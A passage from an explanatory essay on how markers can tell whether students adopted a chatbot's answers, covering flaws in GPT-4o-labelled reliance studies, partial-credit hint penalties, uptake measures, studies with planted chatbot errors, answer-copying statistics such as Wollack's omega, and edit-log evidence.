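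Adding text features to behavioural ones improved accuracy in two of Zheng and colleagues' five models and lowered it in the other three, although they write that combining the two gave a consistent improvement. The accuracy of logistic regression, a simple method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, fell from 0.778 with behavioural features alone to 0.746 with text features added.

To find out which features mattered, the researchers used SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from the individual features. The similarity between the student's message and the quiz question mattered most, and the closer the two were, the more likely the model was to predict "followed". Time on the task came second, with longer conversations also making that prediction more likely, and the complexity of the conversation came third. Whether the student had asked about a concept, a procedure, a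 calculation or a reason made almost no difference.

The first result may reflect students who paste in the question because they want the chatbot to answer it, and then use what it gives them. The researchers found that students were not, on average, pasting in quiz questions, but a minority may have done so, and the SHAP result suggests that students whose messages were closest to the question were the most likely to follow the chatbot. The result could also arise because a student who leaves out the question may get back a request for more detail, as happened with L'Hôpital's rule, and then has no answer to follow. In such cases, similarity would predict the label whatever the student's attitude to the chatbot.

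The second result depends heavily on what counts as following. In the Israeli course, short chats most often ended in copying. When students mainly told the chatbot to solve the problem, they sent a median of 4.5 messages, and 53% of these chats ended with the student submitting the chatbot's text unchanged. The median was 7 messages when students mainly asked for explanations and 8.5 when they mainly asked the chatbot to check an idea, and both kinds of chat led to copying much less often. The two findings are compatible if a longer conversation gives the chatbot more opportunities to contribute something, which counts under the Johns Hopkins rule, but makes the student less likely to hand in its text unchanged.

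### The circularity of the predictions

All of these predictions share a deeper problem. GPT-4o produced the follow labels by reading the quiz question, the chat and the student's answer. The researchers then computed most of the predictors from the same question and chat, and also used GPT-4o to sort the students' questions into types. A model that predicts the labels may be learning what makes students adopt a chatbot's reasoning, or what makes GPT-4o assign the label "followed". The accuracy figure can't distinguish these two possibilities, since even a perfect score would show only that the model could reproduce GPT-4o's labels.

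Suppose 100 students have long chats and 100 have short ones, and half of each group adopt something from the chatbot. GPT-4o labels all the short chats correctly. In the long ones, it wrongly labels 15 of the 50 independent students as having adopted something, because a long chat nearly always contains something that might have helped. Its labels are right for 185 of the 200 students (92.5%), but they show adoption by 65% of students with long chats and 50% of those with short ones. A prediction model fitted to these labels would treat chat length as a predictor of adoption, although the two are unrelated.

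Statisticians have studied this problem in other fields where researchers use AI to label texts. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, warn that treating such labels as error-free can seriously bias later analysis, even when they are more than 90% accurate. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows that when the AI label is the outcome researchers want to explain, avoiding this bias requires labelling errors that are unrelated to the explanatory variables, the true outcome and any hidden factors that influence both. The Johns Hopkins predictions are unlikely to meet this condition because the explanatory variables are properties of the text that GPT-4o read.

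The usual remedy is to have people label a random sample of the data and use their labels to correct the analysis. When good human labels are too expensive, Egami and Shin propose combining at least three imperfect sets of labels, for example from different language models. Both methods could remove some of GPT-4o's quirks. But an expert who reads the same chat and answer doesn't know what the student was thinking either, so human labels are also only informed guesses about adoption.

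A better approach is to base the label on evidence outside the conversation. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), annotators looked at what each participant did on the problem before and after every chat. They recorded whether the participant had made a substantive attempt before asking, or marked this "unknown". For some game theory problems, which had blanks to fill in, they could also record what each blank contained before and after the chat and what the chatbot suggested. If a blank held a wrong number before the chat and the chatbot's number after it, that change is evidence of adoption. Researchers could then test whether the wording of a student's messages predicts adoption, because the label would not depend on anyone's interpretation of those messages.

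## How should partial hints, shared steps and different final answers be counted?

Even with a record of what a student wrote before and after each chat, the marker still has to decide how to count the work, because students often take part of a solution from a chatbot and do the rest themselves. Others take the whole solution and change the end. Two conversations from the Johns Hopkins quizzes show how poorly a yes-or-no label fits such cases.

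### A formula followed and a temperature left in Celsius

The chatbot gave the student who answered 100/20 the formula ΔS = Q/T, where ΔS is the change in entropy, Q the heat and T the temperature. Zheng and colleagues use this conversation as their example of failed application, but they write in the explanation below it that "the student did not follow it and obtained an incorrect result".

This may be a slip, but a marker could defend either version. The answer has the form of the formula the student had just asked for, heat over temperature. Under the rule that GPT-4o received, using even one component of a solution counts as following. But T in this formula means the absolute temperature, so a student who divides by 20 has not done what the formula requires, and the result is nearly 15 times too high.

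The printed reply breaks off after the formula, so readers can't tell whether the chatbot went on to mention kelvin. The student may have ignored part of the advice, or may have used everything the chatbot supplied and made the mistake on a step it didn't cover.

The formula probably came from the chatbot, but the student almost certainly substituted the numbers, since a chatbot would probably have converted the temperature first. With a single label, one of these facts is lost, and a teacher needs both to know whose reasoning is in the answer.

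A student who takes a partial hint from a chatbot can easily reach a different final answer. If a student takes a formula from the chatbot and then completes four steps alone, with an 80% chance of getting each one right, all four will be right only about 41% of the time. In most of the other cases, the student's answer will differ from the one the chatbot would have given, even though the student used its formula.

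### 617 and −618.67

The instructions to GPT-4o include three worked examples for the follow label. In one, the chatbot answered −618.67 and the student submitted 617. Zheng and colleagues label this "not followed" because the two numbers differ.

Elsewhere they quote a chatbot that worked out (1536 − 16384)/24 twice, giving −617.00 and then the correct −618.67. They don't say whether this is the conversation in the worked example, but judging by the figures, it probably is. If so, the student's "different" answer is the chatbot's wrong number without its minus sign, and the right label is "followed". A student might drop the sign by accident, or because the question asked for a size such as an area, but would be unlikely to get 617 by their own arithmetic.

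Even if the two conversations are separate, the label "not followed" is doubtful. The student's number is within 0.3% of the chatbot's, so it could come from using the chatbot's method and making a mistake at the end. The example was part of the instructions, so it may have led GPT-4o to label other near misses the same way.

Oddly, under the rule behind the example, a student who receives a complete solution but miscopies the last line can count as independent, while one who receives a single formula and does everything else alone counts as a follower.

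### What the published counts imply about "followed"

The follow label does not seem to record whether students took over the chatbot's answer. If it did, students labelled as followers would nearly always be right when the chatbot was right and wrong when it was wrong, but the counts that Zheng and colleagues published are far from that pattern. The table below leaves out the 47 conversations in which the chatbot was correct but irrelevant.

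| Chatbot's replies | Right answers among students who followed | Right answers among students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 65 of 131 (50%) | 35 of 81 (43%) |
| Wrong | 17 of 30 (57%) | 9 of 26 (35%) |

Students who followed a wrong chatbot did slightly better than students who followed a correct one. Zheng and colleagues call the 17 cases "serendipitous success", but 17 out of 30 seems too many to explain by luck alone.

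The more likely explanation is that they coded a chatbot as wrong if the chat contained even one error or contradiction. The chatbot that gave both −617.00 and −618.67 therefore counts as wrong, and a student who took the correct figure from it would count as having followed a wrong chatbot but answered correctly. So would a student who took a sound formula from a chat and ignored a later arithmetic mistake.

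GPT-4o's own errors may have contributed too. If it mistakenly flagged an error in 5% of the roughly 260 conversations without a wrong reply, that would account for about 13 of the 56 conversations in the "wrong" row.

Thirty cases are too few to show that following a wrong chatbot is better than following a correct one. The true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 39% to 73%, which includes the 50% for followers of a correct chatbot. But even the lower end is far from zero, so students who "followed" a wrong chatbot in these conversations often didn't adopt the part that was wrong.

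### Standard steps and unusual ones

A marker who looks at a solution's steps instead of the label must decide how much each shared step counts. The earlier formula for final answers, 1 ÷ (1 + m), also applies to steps if m is the share of unaided students who would have used the same step.

Nearly every student who makes progress on the entropy question divides heat by temperature. If 95 in 100 unaided students would do so, finding Q/T in an answer raises the probability of adoption from 50% to only 51%. The student's request for the formula is better evidence. If only one unaided student in 200 would submit 617, however, a match with the chatbot's −617.00 raises the probability from 50% to over 99%, provided the chatbot did give that figure.

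Whether a method is unusual depends on the class. One that seems unusual to an outside marker may be the one the lecturer taught last week, in which case many students will use it whether or not they opened the chat. Steps that follow from one another count only once. A student who has written 100/293 will get 0.34 with any calculator, so the match on 0.34 adds nothing to the match on 100/293.

The marker also needs to know whether the student or the chatbot produced a shared step first. Language-learning researchers have a strict method for this. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026) recorded 78 university learners of German looking for differences between two pictures, once with another student and once with a voice-based AI system. Before each conversation, the learners described a picture alone. The researchers counted a word as taken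 up from the partner only at the learner's first use of it, and used the solo description as a baseline for what the learner could already say.

Applied to a quiz, this rule would mean counting a step as the chatbot's only if it appears in a reply before it appears in anything the student has written. That protects a student who typed "I get 100/293, is that right?" but not one who did the same work on paper, because a quiz has no solo description to compare with. The rule also makes a finding of adoption more likely when the chatbot writes a lot, since a reply with a full solution includes every step before the student has written much. Scheinberg and colleagues had a similar problem because their AI system talked more than the human partners did, and they had to adjust for the amount of speech before comparing the two.

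A person's steps are easier to compare with an AI system's when the person has to work through the same ones. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, an experiment in which 233 people checked factual claims. One claim about an international trade agreement was split into three: that it is a treaty, that its purpose was to extend the trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to it. Participants could accept the system's verdict on one part and reject it on another, so the researchers could measure reliance on each part. The stepwise procedure helped people detect misleading advice but did not improve results overall.

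Jin and colleagues similarly code students' reliance separately for each piece of knowledge a programming task requires. Quiz answers rarely contain that much detail, but small differences in what students submit can matter. The answer 100/20 shows both the formula and the mistake, which typing 5 would have hidden.

### Partial credit for hints

Teachers had to decide how much a hint should lower a student's score long before chatbots existed. ASSISTments, a free online tutoring system run from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, usually offers three or four hints on each problem, the last of which gives the solution. Its normal scoring counted only whether a student's first action was a correct answer. E-TRIALS's *Partial Credit*, a page by researchers who work with the system, points out that this treats a child who tries and gets it wrong the same as a child who asks for a hint. It also makes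 no difference whether the first child then gets the problem right on the second try or makes four more guesses and uses every hint. In *Extending Knowledge Tracing to Allow Partial Credit* (2013), Wang and Heffernan proposed a score that moves closer to zero with each extra attempt or hint.

Ostrow, Donnelly and Heffernan, in *Optimizing Partial Credit Algorithms to Predict Student Performance*, worked out how large the deductions should be. Their formula is

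score = 1 − (attempts × penalty per attempt) − (hints × penalty per hint)

with a minimum of zero. If an attempt costs 0.05 and a hint costs 0.1, a student who makes three attempts and uses one hint scores 1 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.75. The researchers tried 441 combinations of penalties on 866,862 problems that 20,206 students had solved in the 2012–13 school year. For each combination they checked how well the score on one problem predicted whether the student would get the next one right.

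Penalties of 0.3 or less worked best, and scoring the first attempt as right or wrong was consistently among the poorer predictors. The gain was modest, since the best combinations explained about 9% of the variation in next answers and the worst about 7%. The size of the hint penalty made no reliable difference, which the researchers attributed to students rarely using hints.

Their results for one setting, which took 0.1 off the score for each hint and each attempt, suggest how finely to grade help. Students with a full score got the next problem right 80% of the time, compared with 73% for those on 0.9 and 66% for those on 0.8. Students on the seven scores from 0.1 to 0.7 all did about equally well, at 57% to 60%, and those on zero got 47%. There were about as many zeros as problems on which students clicked through to the solution, so most zeros probably came from those cases. The useful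 distinctions were therefore between little or no help, some help and the whole solution.

Counting hints is harder with a chatbot than in ASSISTments, where hints come in a fixed order and the second hint on a problem gives every student the same help. A chatbot may answer a narrow question with a complete solution that the student didn't ask for, or take six messages to say what one hint would have said. Partial hints can also add up to a proof even if no single message gives it away, so a marker has to consider all the help the student had received by the end of the chat. Chen and colleagues reproduce chats from their proof course in which increasingly direct requests drew out more of the solution, and one in which the student asked the chatbot to continue instead of attempting the check it had proposed.

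### Conversational uptake

Education researchers have another measure that seems well suited to this purpose, called uptake. Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Conversational Uptake*, define it as building on what the other speaker has contributed, for example by acknowledging, repeating or reformulating it. They studied how teachers take up pupils' ideas, using 2,246 exchanges from mathematics lessons in American elementary schools. Raters scored uptake as high when a pupil said there weren't enough seeds, and the teacher repeated this and asked how the pupil could tell that a certain answer made no sense. They scored it as low when a pupil said "Because the base of it is a hexagon" and the teacher called on someone else.

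Demszky and colleagues compared two ways of automating the score. The simpler one counts how many of the pupil's words reappear in the teacher's reply. The other trains a language model to distinguish the real reply from replies taken at random from other exchanges. If the model can't tell them apart, the reply doesn't depend on what the pupil said, so there is no uptake. The second method detected answers and rewordings that share few words with what the pupil said, but its correlation with the raters' scores was only slightly higher, at 0.54 against 0.52 for counting words. The raters agreed only modestly with each other, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.29, where 1 is perfect.

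The method also needs enough text to analyse. Demszky and colleagues dropped pupils' remarks of fewer than five words, such as "one-third", because even experts found them hard to label. Most numerical quiz answers also have fewer than five words.

Other researchers have since reversed the measure to ask how students build on a chatbot's replies. Zahra, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fluency Without Evidence*, studied two graduate courses on research methods in which a chatbot was supposed to reply with questions. One researcher coded whether students responded to its question, asked a related one, revised an idea, challenged the chatbot, ignored it or changed the subject. Students ignored its questions or suggestions about a quarter of the time, often to paste in what appears to have been the instructor's next question. The codes for revising and challenging are the most helpful for judging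 adoption, because a student who writes that her earlier claim was mistaken has recorded what she thought before.

*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate 9,490 tutoring chats on a five-level uptake scale from −1 to +1. Chats from datasets built to test AI tutors averaged between 0.59 and 0.80. Chats with two chatbots that real students used without any built-in tutoring method averaged about zero.

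Low uptake doesn't necessarily mean that a student reasoned independently. Neagu and colleagues measure whether a student goes along with how the chatbot runs the conversation. A student who refuses its guiding questions and demands the answer therefore gets a lower score than one who answers every question, even though the second student may have done far more of the reasoning. In one of their chats, the chatbot kept giving hints until the student refused to continue and demanded the answer, which it then revealed. The researchers acknowledge that their score doesn't show whether uptake helps students learn.

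Uptake scores also depend on one remark following another. *DeliChess* (2026), a study of groups solving chess puzzles together, counted a remark as taken up if someone else responded suitably within the next three remarks. It notes that this doesn't establish that the remark prompted the response. Likewise, a student may have taken a formula from the lecture notes even if it appears in their answer after the chatbot gave it.

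### A graded record

Uptake scores describe the conversation and hint penalties describe the amount of help, but neither identifies which part of the answer came from the chatbot. A marker can record this directly. For each part of the solution, the question is whether the chatbot supplied it before the student had shown it, and whether it is in the submitted answer. Four kinds of part cover most quiz questions:

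- a fact or formula, which the student could have looked up
- the method, meaning the choice of approach and the order of the steps
- an intermediate step worked out for this particular problem
- the final result

The marker also notes what the student added, such as a unit conversion, a correction or a new example, and writes "unknown" where there is no evidence in the log either way. The table applies this to cases already described. The last row covers the invented student who reports an answer and asks the chatbot to check it.

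| Case | Fact or formula | Method | Intermediate step | Final result | What the student added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered 100/293 | chatbot | student | student, unless the chatbot mentioned kelvin | student | put in the numbers, probably converted the temperature |
| Answered 100/20 | chatbot | student | student, wrongly | student, wrong | put in the numbers |
| Answered 617 after the chatbot gave −617.00 | unknown | unknown | unknown | chatbot, wrong | removed the minus sign |
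| Answered 617 after the chatbot gave only −618.67 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Shai's two matrices | unknown | unknown | none | one matrix from the chatbot, the other partly | three changed numbers |
| "I get 100/293, is that right?" | student | student | student | student | everything |

Both entropy students get "student" under method because they already knew they needed a formula linking heat to entropy. The table also removes the contradiction over 100/20, because the marker can record that the formula came from the chatbot and the mistake from the student instead of choosing one description for the whole answer. A different final answer changes only the entry for the final result.

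The four parts can't be ranked from light to heavy reliance, because how much of the tested reasoning each one replaces depends on the quiz. For the division behind −617.00, suppose the student set up the expression (1536 − 16384)/24 and asked the chatbot only to evaluate it, which it did incorrectly. In a calculus quiz that tests how to set up such expressions, the student still did most of the tested reasoning, even though the final result came from the chatbot. But in a quiz that tests whether students remember how entropy depends on temperature, a student who takes the formula from the chatbot has been given most of the answer. Adding the entries into a single score would hide these differences.

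Each entry also needs a note of how certain it is. "Chatbot" under final result for 617 would be nearly certain if the two conversations were the same, because the number is so unusual. "Chatbot" under formula for the entropy students is less certain, because the only evidence is that they asked for it.

More columns give two markers more chances to disagree, and this record is untested. The ASSISTments work suggests a test. If the entries are valid, students who took the method from a chatbot should do worse on the next question of the same kind than students who took only a fact. The comparison would be most informative if both groups answered that question without the chatbot.

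## What do students' answers show when the chatbot is wrong?

When a student submits a chatbot's mistake, the marker has better evidence that she adopted its answer than when she submits its correct answer, because few students working alone would make the same mistake. If the chatbot was wrong and the student submitted the right answer, she can't have copied it from that reply, so she either did some work of her own or found help elsewhere.

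Researchers can produce chatbot mistakes deliberately, either by writing errors into a chatbot's replies or by setting a task that it usually gets wrong.

### Errors planted in a statistics lesson

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied 177 college students and adult learners who used a chatbot for introductory statistics. The researchers had programmed the chatbot to make specific factual errors about the material. Participants worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines as they chose. Each chatbot reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

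According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from Li's university, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. When they encountered errors, they got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60% to 66% for participants whose chatbot made none. Learners who encountered errors therefore seem to have given at most half as many right answers as they otherwise would have. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning it lacked full random assignment, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

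Neither figure measures how often learners adopted the chatbot's errors. Some learners may have noticed an error without pressing the button, and others may have been confused by the chatbot but made a different mistake.

The learners' reasons for missing the errors matter more to a marker. Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't help someone who knows little or is mistaken. Others were new to the topic and assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right. Learners who trusted it less reported its errors more often.

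In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tried two changes to the chatbot's style. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, but did not lead them to consult other resources more. Friedman and Nyanyo (2026) also concluded that changing the length of replies may not be enough to support critical thinking. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong replies, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Constant uncertainty gives no clue about which replies to doubt, so these learners may have trusted all of them less. How often students repeat an error evidently depends on how the chatbot words it, so a rate measured with one chatbot may not apply to another.

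### A programming task that the chatbot could not do

In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, Rahe and Maalej (2025) relied on the chatbot's own mistakes rather than planting errors. In late 2023 they gave 37 beginners at the University of Hamburg an exercise designed to be hard for GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the study's chatbot. The main problem was to make a short program crash in a particular way. The obvious approach of passing it an empty value wherever possible did not work, so students had to trace the code. Only 8.8% of the chatbot's 80 solutions to this problem were correct.

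Of the 37 students, 23 used the chatbot. Rahe and Maalej looked at what changed between one submission and the next when a student had used the chatbot in between:

- 54.3% of the new submissions were the chatbot's code with no meaningful change
- 13.6% used an approach from its code
- 11.1% borrowed a piece of syntax
- 2.5% followed a written explanation
- 18.5% had no visible connection with its replies

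The chatbot's solutions to the main problem were nearly all wrong, so most of what students copied must have been wrong too. But no student submitted the chatbot's code as a first attempt. Most tried the problem themselves, failed, and then asked for a solution.

The web page tested each submission immediately, so students soon learned that the copied code was wrong. Many pasted the error message back into the chat and got another wrong solution. Of the 37, 62% eventually solved the whole exercise, so a marker who saw only the final submissions would have missed most of the copying. In a quiz without automatic tests, the first copied mistake might well have been the final answer.

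After several failed attempts, the chatbot wrongly told one student, whom the researchers call GCL, that the program had no fault and that the problem therefore had no solution. GCL decided that the researchers had set an impossible task as a trick, suspected a connection with psychology, and ended the session. Comparing code could not have revealed that GCL had accepted the chatbot's claim.

A wrong submission can also follow a correct reply. Another student received a working solution containing a keyword that the test program did not accept. The chatbot removed the keyword when asked, but the student pasted in only part of the corrected code, leaving the keyword in place, and told the chatbot that its correction had failed. The student needed nine more minutes to submit the right answer.

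### Wrong help and right answers

Students sometimes do well even when a chatbot gives them wrong help. In *Help or Hype?*, Mirza and Rebello (2025) found that students who used ChatGPT on a physics problem in a formal assessment generally did better than those who didn't, although some of its replies were wrong.

*From Intuition to Understanding* (Weijers, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 165 students from an introductory university physics course. The students took a test on forces and motion, and then one group discussed with GPT-4o the questions they had got wrong, while a control group discussed the history of physics with it. The researchers told the students that the AI could get up to 40% of questions wrong, which was roughly accurate, since GPT-4o scored 59% on the first test. On a second test of the same concepts, the group that had discussed its mistakes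 scored 10.5 percentage points higher than the control group.

Six physics graduate students graded all 822 of these discussions. Nearly 20% contained at least one definite error, and in 6% the student accepted a wrong explanation and appeared to learn the concept incorrectly. But students did about equally well on the matching question in the second test whether the AI had explained the key concept clearly or wrongly.

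This may be partly because the instructions to GPT-4o included the correct option for each question. Its errors were therefore mostly in the reasoning, and a student could take both the right option and a bad explanation from a chat. In a graded quiz, her answer would not show that the reasoning she adopted was wrong.

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 learners twelve mathematics problems and randomly assigned them to receive feedback that contained errors every time, half the time or never, or to receive no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still improved more than those who got none. They also spent longer on the problems and reported more confusion, and the researchers suggest that noticing the errors made them think harder. This seems to conflict with the statistics study, but people probably find it easier to distrust help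 that is always wrong than help that is occasionally wrong. Learners who knew more beforehand were also better at recognising wrong feedback. A student who avoids the chatbot's mistake may therefore have used its reply heavily and corrected it.

### Flawed suggestions for an essay

Planting flawed suggestions also lets researchers create right and wrong choices in writing tasks, which usually have none. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) asked students in a data science course to draft a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 then returned eight suggestions for each draft, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One of the flawed suggestions recommended a made-up or misapplied theory, with references that did not exist.

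The 65 students who could accept or reject each suggestion without giving a reason accepted 65% of the flawed ones and 81% of the sound ones. The 64 who had to write a short reason for every decision accepted 41% of the flawed ones and 86% of the sound ones. The requirement therefore made students better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones. But a student who rejected a flawed suggestion had not necessarily seen the flaw, since some gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for every flawed suggestion.

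### How testing agencies measure copying

Testing agencies had a similar problem long before chatbots, with students who copied from a neighbour in multiple-choice exams. Some of their statistics count only shared mistakes. *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees* (Holland, 1996) describes one of these, the K-index, which the American testing company ETS uses. Bellezza & Bellezza (1989), a guide to a related method, gives the example of two students who both got the same 20 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 18 of them. If each question had three wrong options and students picked among them at random, agreement on 18 or more would happen about once in four million pairs. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so the true probability would be higher.

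Wollack's omega, which Sunbul and Yormaz describe as one of the most frequently used answer-copying statistics, counts all matches, right and wrong. It compares the matches between a suspected copier and a suspected source with the number to expect if the copier had worked alone:

ω = (observed matches − expected matches) ÷ √(sum of πᵢ × (1 − πᵢ))

Here πᵢ is the probability that a student of the copier's ability, working alone, would choose the source's answer to question i. The expected number of matches is the sum of these probabilities. The denominator is the standard deviation, which is how much the number of matches typically varies by chance.

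Suppose the source gets 15 of 20 questions right and the copier takes every answer, so she also scores 15. A student able to earn that score without copying might have a 75% chance of getting each question right and, with three wrong options, about an 8% chance of picking any particular wrong answer.

| Source's answer | Questions | Expected matches | Observed matches | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
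| right | 15 | 11.25 | 15 | 3.75 |
| wrong | 5 | 0.42 | 5 | 4.58 |

The total surplus is about 8.3 matches and the standard deviation about 1.8, so ω is about 4.7. Under the index's normal curve, fewer than one honest student in 500,000 would score that high. The index counts every match equally, but the five shared mistakes still account for more than half of the surplus because a student working alone would hardly ever make them. The M4 index, which Zopluoglu (2019) explains, models matching right answers and matching wrong answers separately.

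Even a very high value on an answer-copying index does not prove copying. Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014, *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*) point out that students with similar schooling tend to give similar answers, and that any such index will sometimes flag innocent people. Officials in Colombia use an index to look for exam rooms with many flagged students, and everyone in such a room has to retake the test under stricter supervision.

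### When many students consult the same chatbot

Comparing students with each other is misleading when a whole class may have used the same chatbot. Two students who never spoke may share three odd mistakes because both asked it, and an index would then show the pattern expected if one had copied from the other. A marker should compare each student with the chatbot instead. The omega index allows this because one version treats the source's answers as fixed and only the student's as random.

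The expected matches are harder to estimate. Researchers usually base them on the answers of everyone who took the test, including students who used the chatbot. If 2% of unaided students would make a certain mistake, and 40% of the class copy it from the chatbot, about 41% of the class will make it. By the earlier calculation, a marker who took 41% as the unaided rate would put the probability that a student with a matching answer adopted it from the chatbot at 71% instead of 98%. The unaided rate should come from a class that had no access to a chatbot, such as an earlier year's.

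A chatbot's answers can also vary from one conversation to the next. KQED, an American public broadcaster, reported that ChatGPT answered the same algebra question in three different ways and was right seven times out of ten. A marker therefore can't assume that every student who asked saw the same mistake. This matters less if the marker has the chat log, which contains the reply the student saw.

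Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, looked for a method that needs no chat log. They prepared multiple-choice questions that tended to draw a particular wrong answer from chatbots. For each question they estimated p, the probability that a chatbot gives that answer, and q, the probability that a student working alone does. Each match multiplies the odds of copying by p/q. With p at 0.9, a match raises the odds 18-fold if q is 0.05 but threefold if q is 0.3, so this test, unlike omega, gives more weight to mistakes that students rarely make on their own.

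For a 20-question assignment built around three chatbots, Braun and colleagues calculated that the test would catch at least 95% of students who copied throughout and wrongly flag fewer than 8 in 10,000 others. These figures come from the chatbots' replies and five researchers' estimates of q; no students took the assignment. When they set q at 0.5 for every question, as a cautious fallback, the rate of false flags rose to about 2%. It rose to about 26% for two chatbots they had not planned for. The method does not cover students who copy only a few answers.

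### Repeating a mistake after checking it

A student can repeat a chatbot's mistake even after trying to check it. In the statistics study, some learners compared replies with their own knowledge, which was reasonable but did not help when that knowledge was wrong. A few of Tao and colleagues' students considered how a flawed suggestion related to their own argument and still missed the flaw. Asking the chatbot to check itself may not help either. In the Hamburg experiment, it told one student that a solution would work even though the test program had rejected it.

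Some students who repeat a chatbot's mistake would have made it anyway. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) examined decisions about tutoring and counted participants as over-relying when both they and the AI got a question wrong. By that measure, even the control group, which saw no AI advice, showed some over-reliance, though significantly less than the groups that saw it. Only the difference between the groups can come from the advice.

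A mistake shared with the chatbot is much better evidence of where an answer came from than of how little the student thought about it. To judge how much the student thought, a marker has to look at what the student did after the wrong reply, such as asking for a derivation or redoing the calculation.

### Why teachers should not plant errors in graded work

Although natural mistakes are very informative, it would be unfair in marked work for a teacher to build mistakes into a class chatbot to see who repeats them. The teacher would be giving students false information through a tool she had allowed them to use, then taking marks off for believing it. In the statistics study, errors that learners did not detect harmed their learning and their confidence in their own ability.

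Some students would also be harmed more than others. Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors, according to Stevens News. Women, and learners who knew less about the subject beforehand, lost more accuracy when they encountered errors. Marks from such a quiz would partly reflect these differences.

The researchers who exposed students to AI errors took precautions that a graded quiz rules out. Participation in the Hamburg experiment was voluntary and had no effect on course grades. Weijers and colleagues warned students about the AI's error rate before they began. Tao and colleagues ran their exercise anonymously in class, then held a discussion where students could compare their decisions. A teacher could also run an anonymous exercise followed by a discussion, but it would show only how the class handles bad advice, not how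 any one student does.

### Natural mistakes are becoming rare

Without planted errors, markers have to rely on the chatbot's own mistakes, which become rarer every year. In the 2024 research that KQED reported, single answers from ChatGPT were wrong 25% of the time in basic high-school algebra and 47% in intermediate algebra. After their physics experiment, Weijers and colleagues gave the same test to o3, a later OpenAI model, which scored 83%, compared with 59% for GPT-4o. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, found factual errors in five of the 3,617 messages that an AI tutor drafted.

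In *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, Lepp and Kaimre (2026) gave five chatbots the real tests and exam from a first-year course at the University of Tartu in Estonia. All five scored higher than the average student, and they did better on most of the assessments than a year before. They still made mistakes with interfaces and abstract classes, two ways of organising a program that beginners also find difficult, and with questions that relied on images.

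If a chatbot gets one question in 50 wrong, about two-thirds of 20-question quizzes will contain none of its mistakes. On those quizzes, a student who copies every answer has the same answers as one who knows them all. A single mistake is still weak evidence of copying. A student who copies all 20 answers from a chatbot that makes one mistake scores 19, and her ω is only about 2.0, which about one honest student in 45 would exceed.

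The mistakes that chatbots still make are also weaker evidence that a student adopted the chatbot's answer, because many are on questions that students find hard too, where a student is more likely to make the same mistake independently. However good chatbots become, they will still give wrong answers to students who leave out part of a question or mistype a number. A student who submits one of those answers has adopted the chatbot's working, even though the mistake came from what she typed.

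## What do edit logs, keystrokes and students' own accounts add?

Chatbots now make few mistakes for students to repeat, so markers need evidence beyond the submitted answer. Edit histories and keystroke logs record part of what happens between the chatbot's reply and the submission, and students can describe the rest.

An experiment suggests that edit histories help teachers identify AI use. In *Editrail*, Zhang, Jhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 students as they solved two Python programming problems with AI help. Twelve programming instructors then examined two versions of the records. One showed the AI's contributions as trails through the student's edits, and the other contained only the code and chat logs. The instructors identified AI use faster and more accurately with the trails. The group of instructors was small, the researchers were testing their own tool, and seeing where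 AI code entered a program is easier than judging what the student understood of it. But the version without trails contained the same evidence that most markers of chatbot-assisted work have. According to the researchers' survey of 27 lead instructors, teachers without such tools often rely on hints such as unusual style, syntax the class had not covered, or a suspiciously polished solution.

### Matching each request with the edits that follow

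Jin and colleagues' framework, RelianceScope, pairs students' chat messages with their code edits. It divides a student's session into segments, each about one piece of knowledge, such as how to write a loop. A segment contains the messages on that subject, from a single question and reply to a long exchange, and the changes the student made to the code at the time. Coders assign each segment one level for how the student asked for help and another for how the student used the reply.

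| Level | Asking for help | Using the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | signals only that help is needed: pastes in the task, requests the answer, follows the chatbot's lead | takes the reply as it comes: copies it, retypes it, or reads it and moves on |
| Active | specifies what help is needed: asks about a particular error or concept | works on the reply: customises the code, corrects an error the chatbot pointed out, asks for clarification |
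| Constructive | decides what form the help should take: asks for a hint or an example, or checks an idea of their own | adapts the reply: experiments with it, or writes their own work from an outline |

Three levels on each axis give nine patterns. The researchers tried them out on an assignment in a university web programming course, in which students had 20 minutes to build a to-do list in six steps with Vue.js, a toolkit for interactive web pages that they had studied in class the week before. Students could use a chatbot running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The system saved a copy of the code three seconds after each change and separately recorded any single edit longer than two characters, which was probably a paste.

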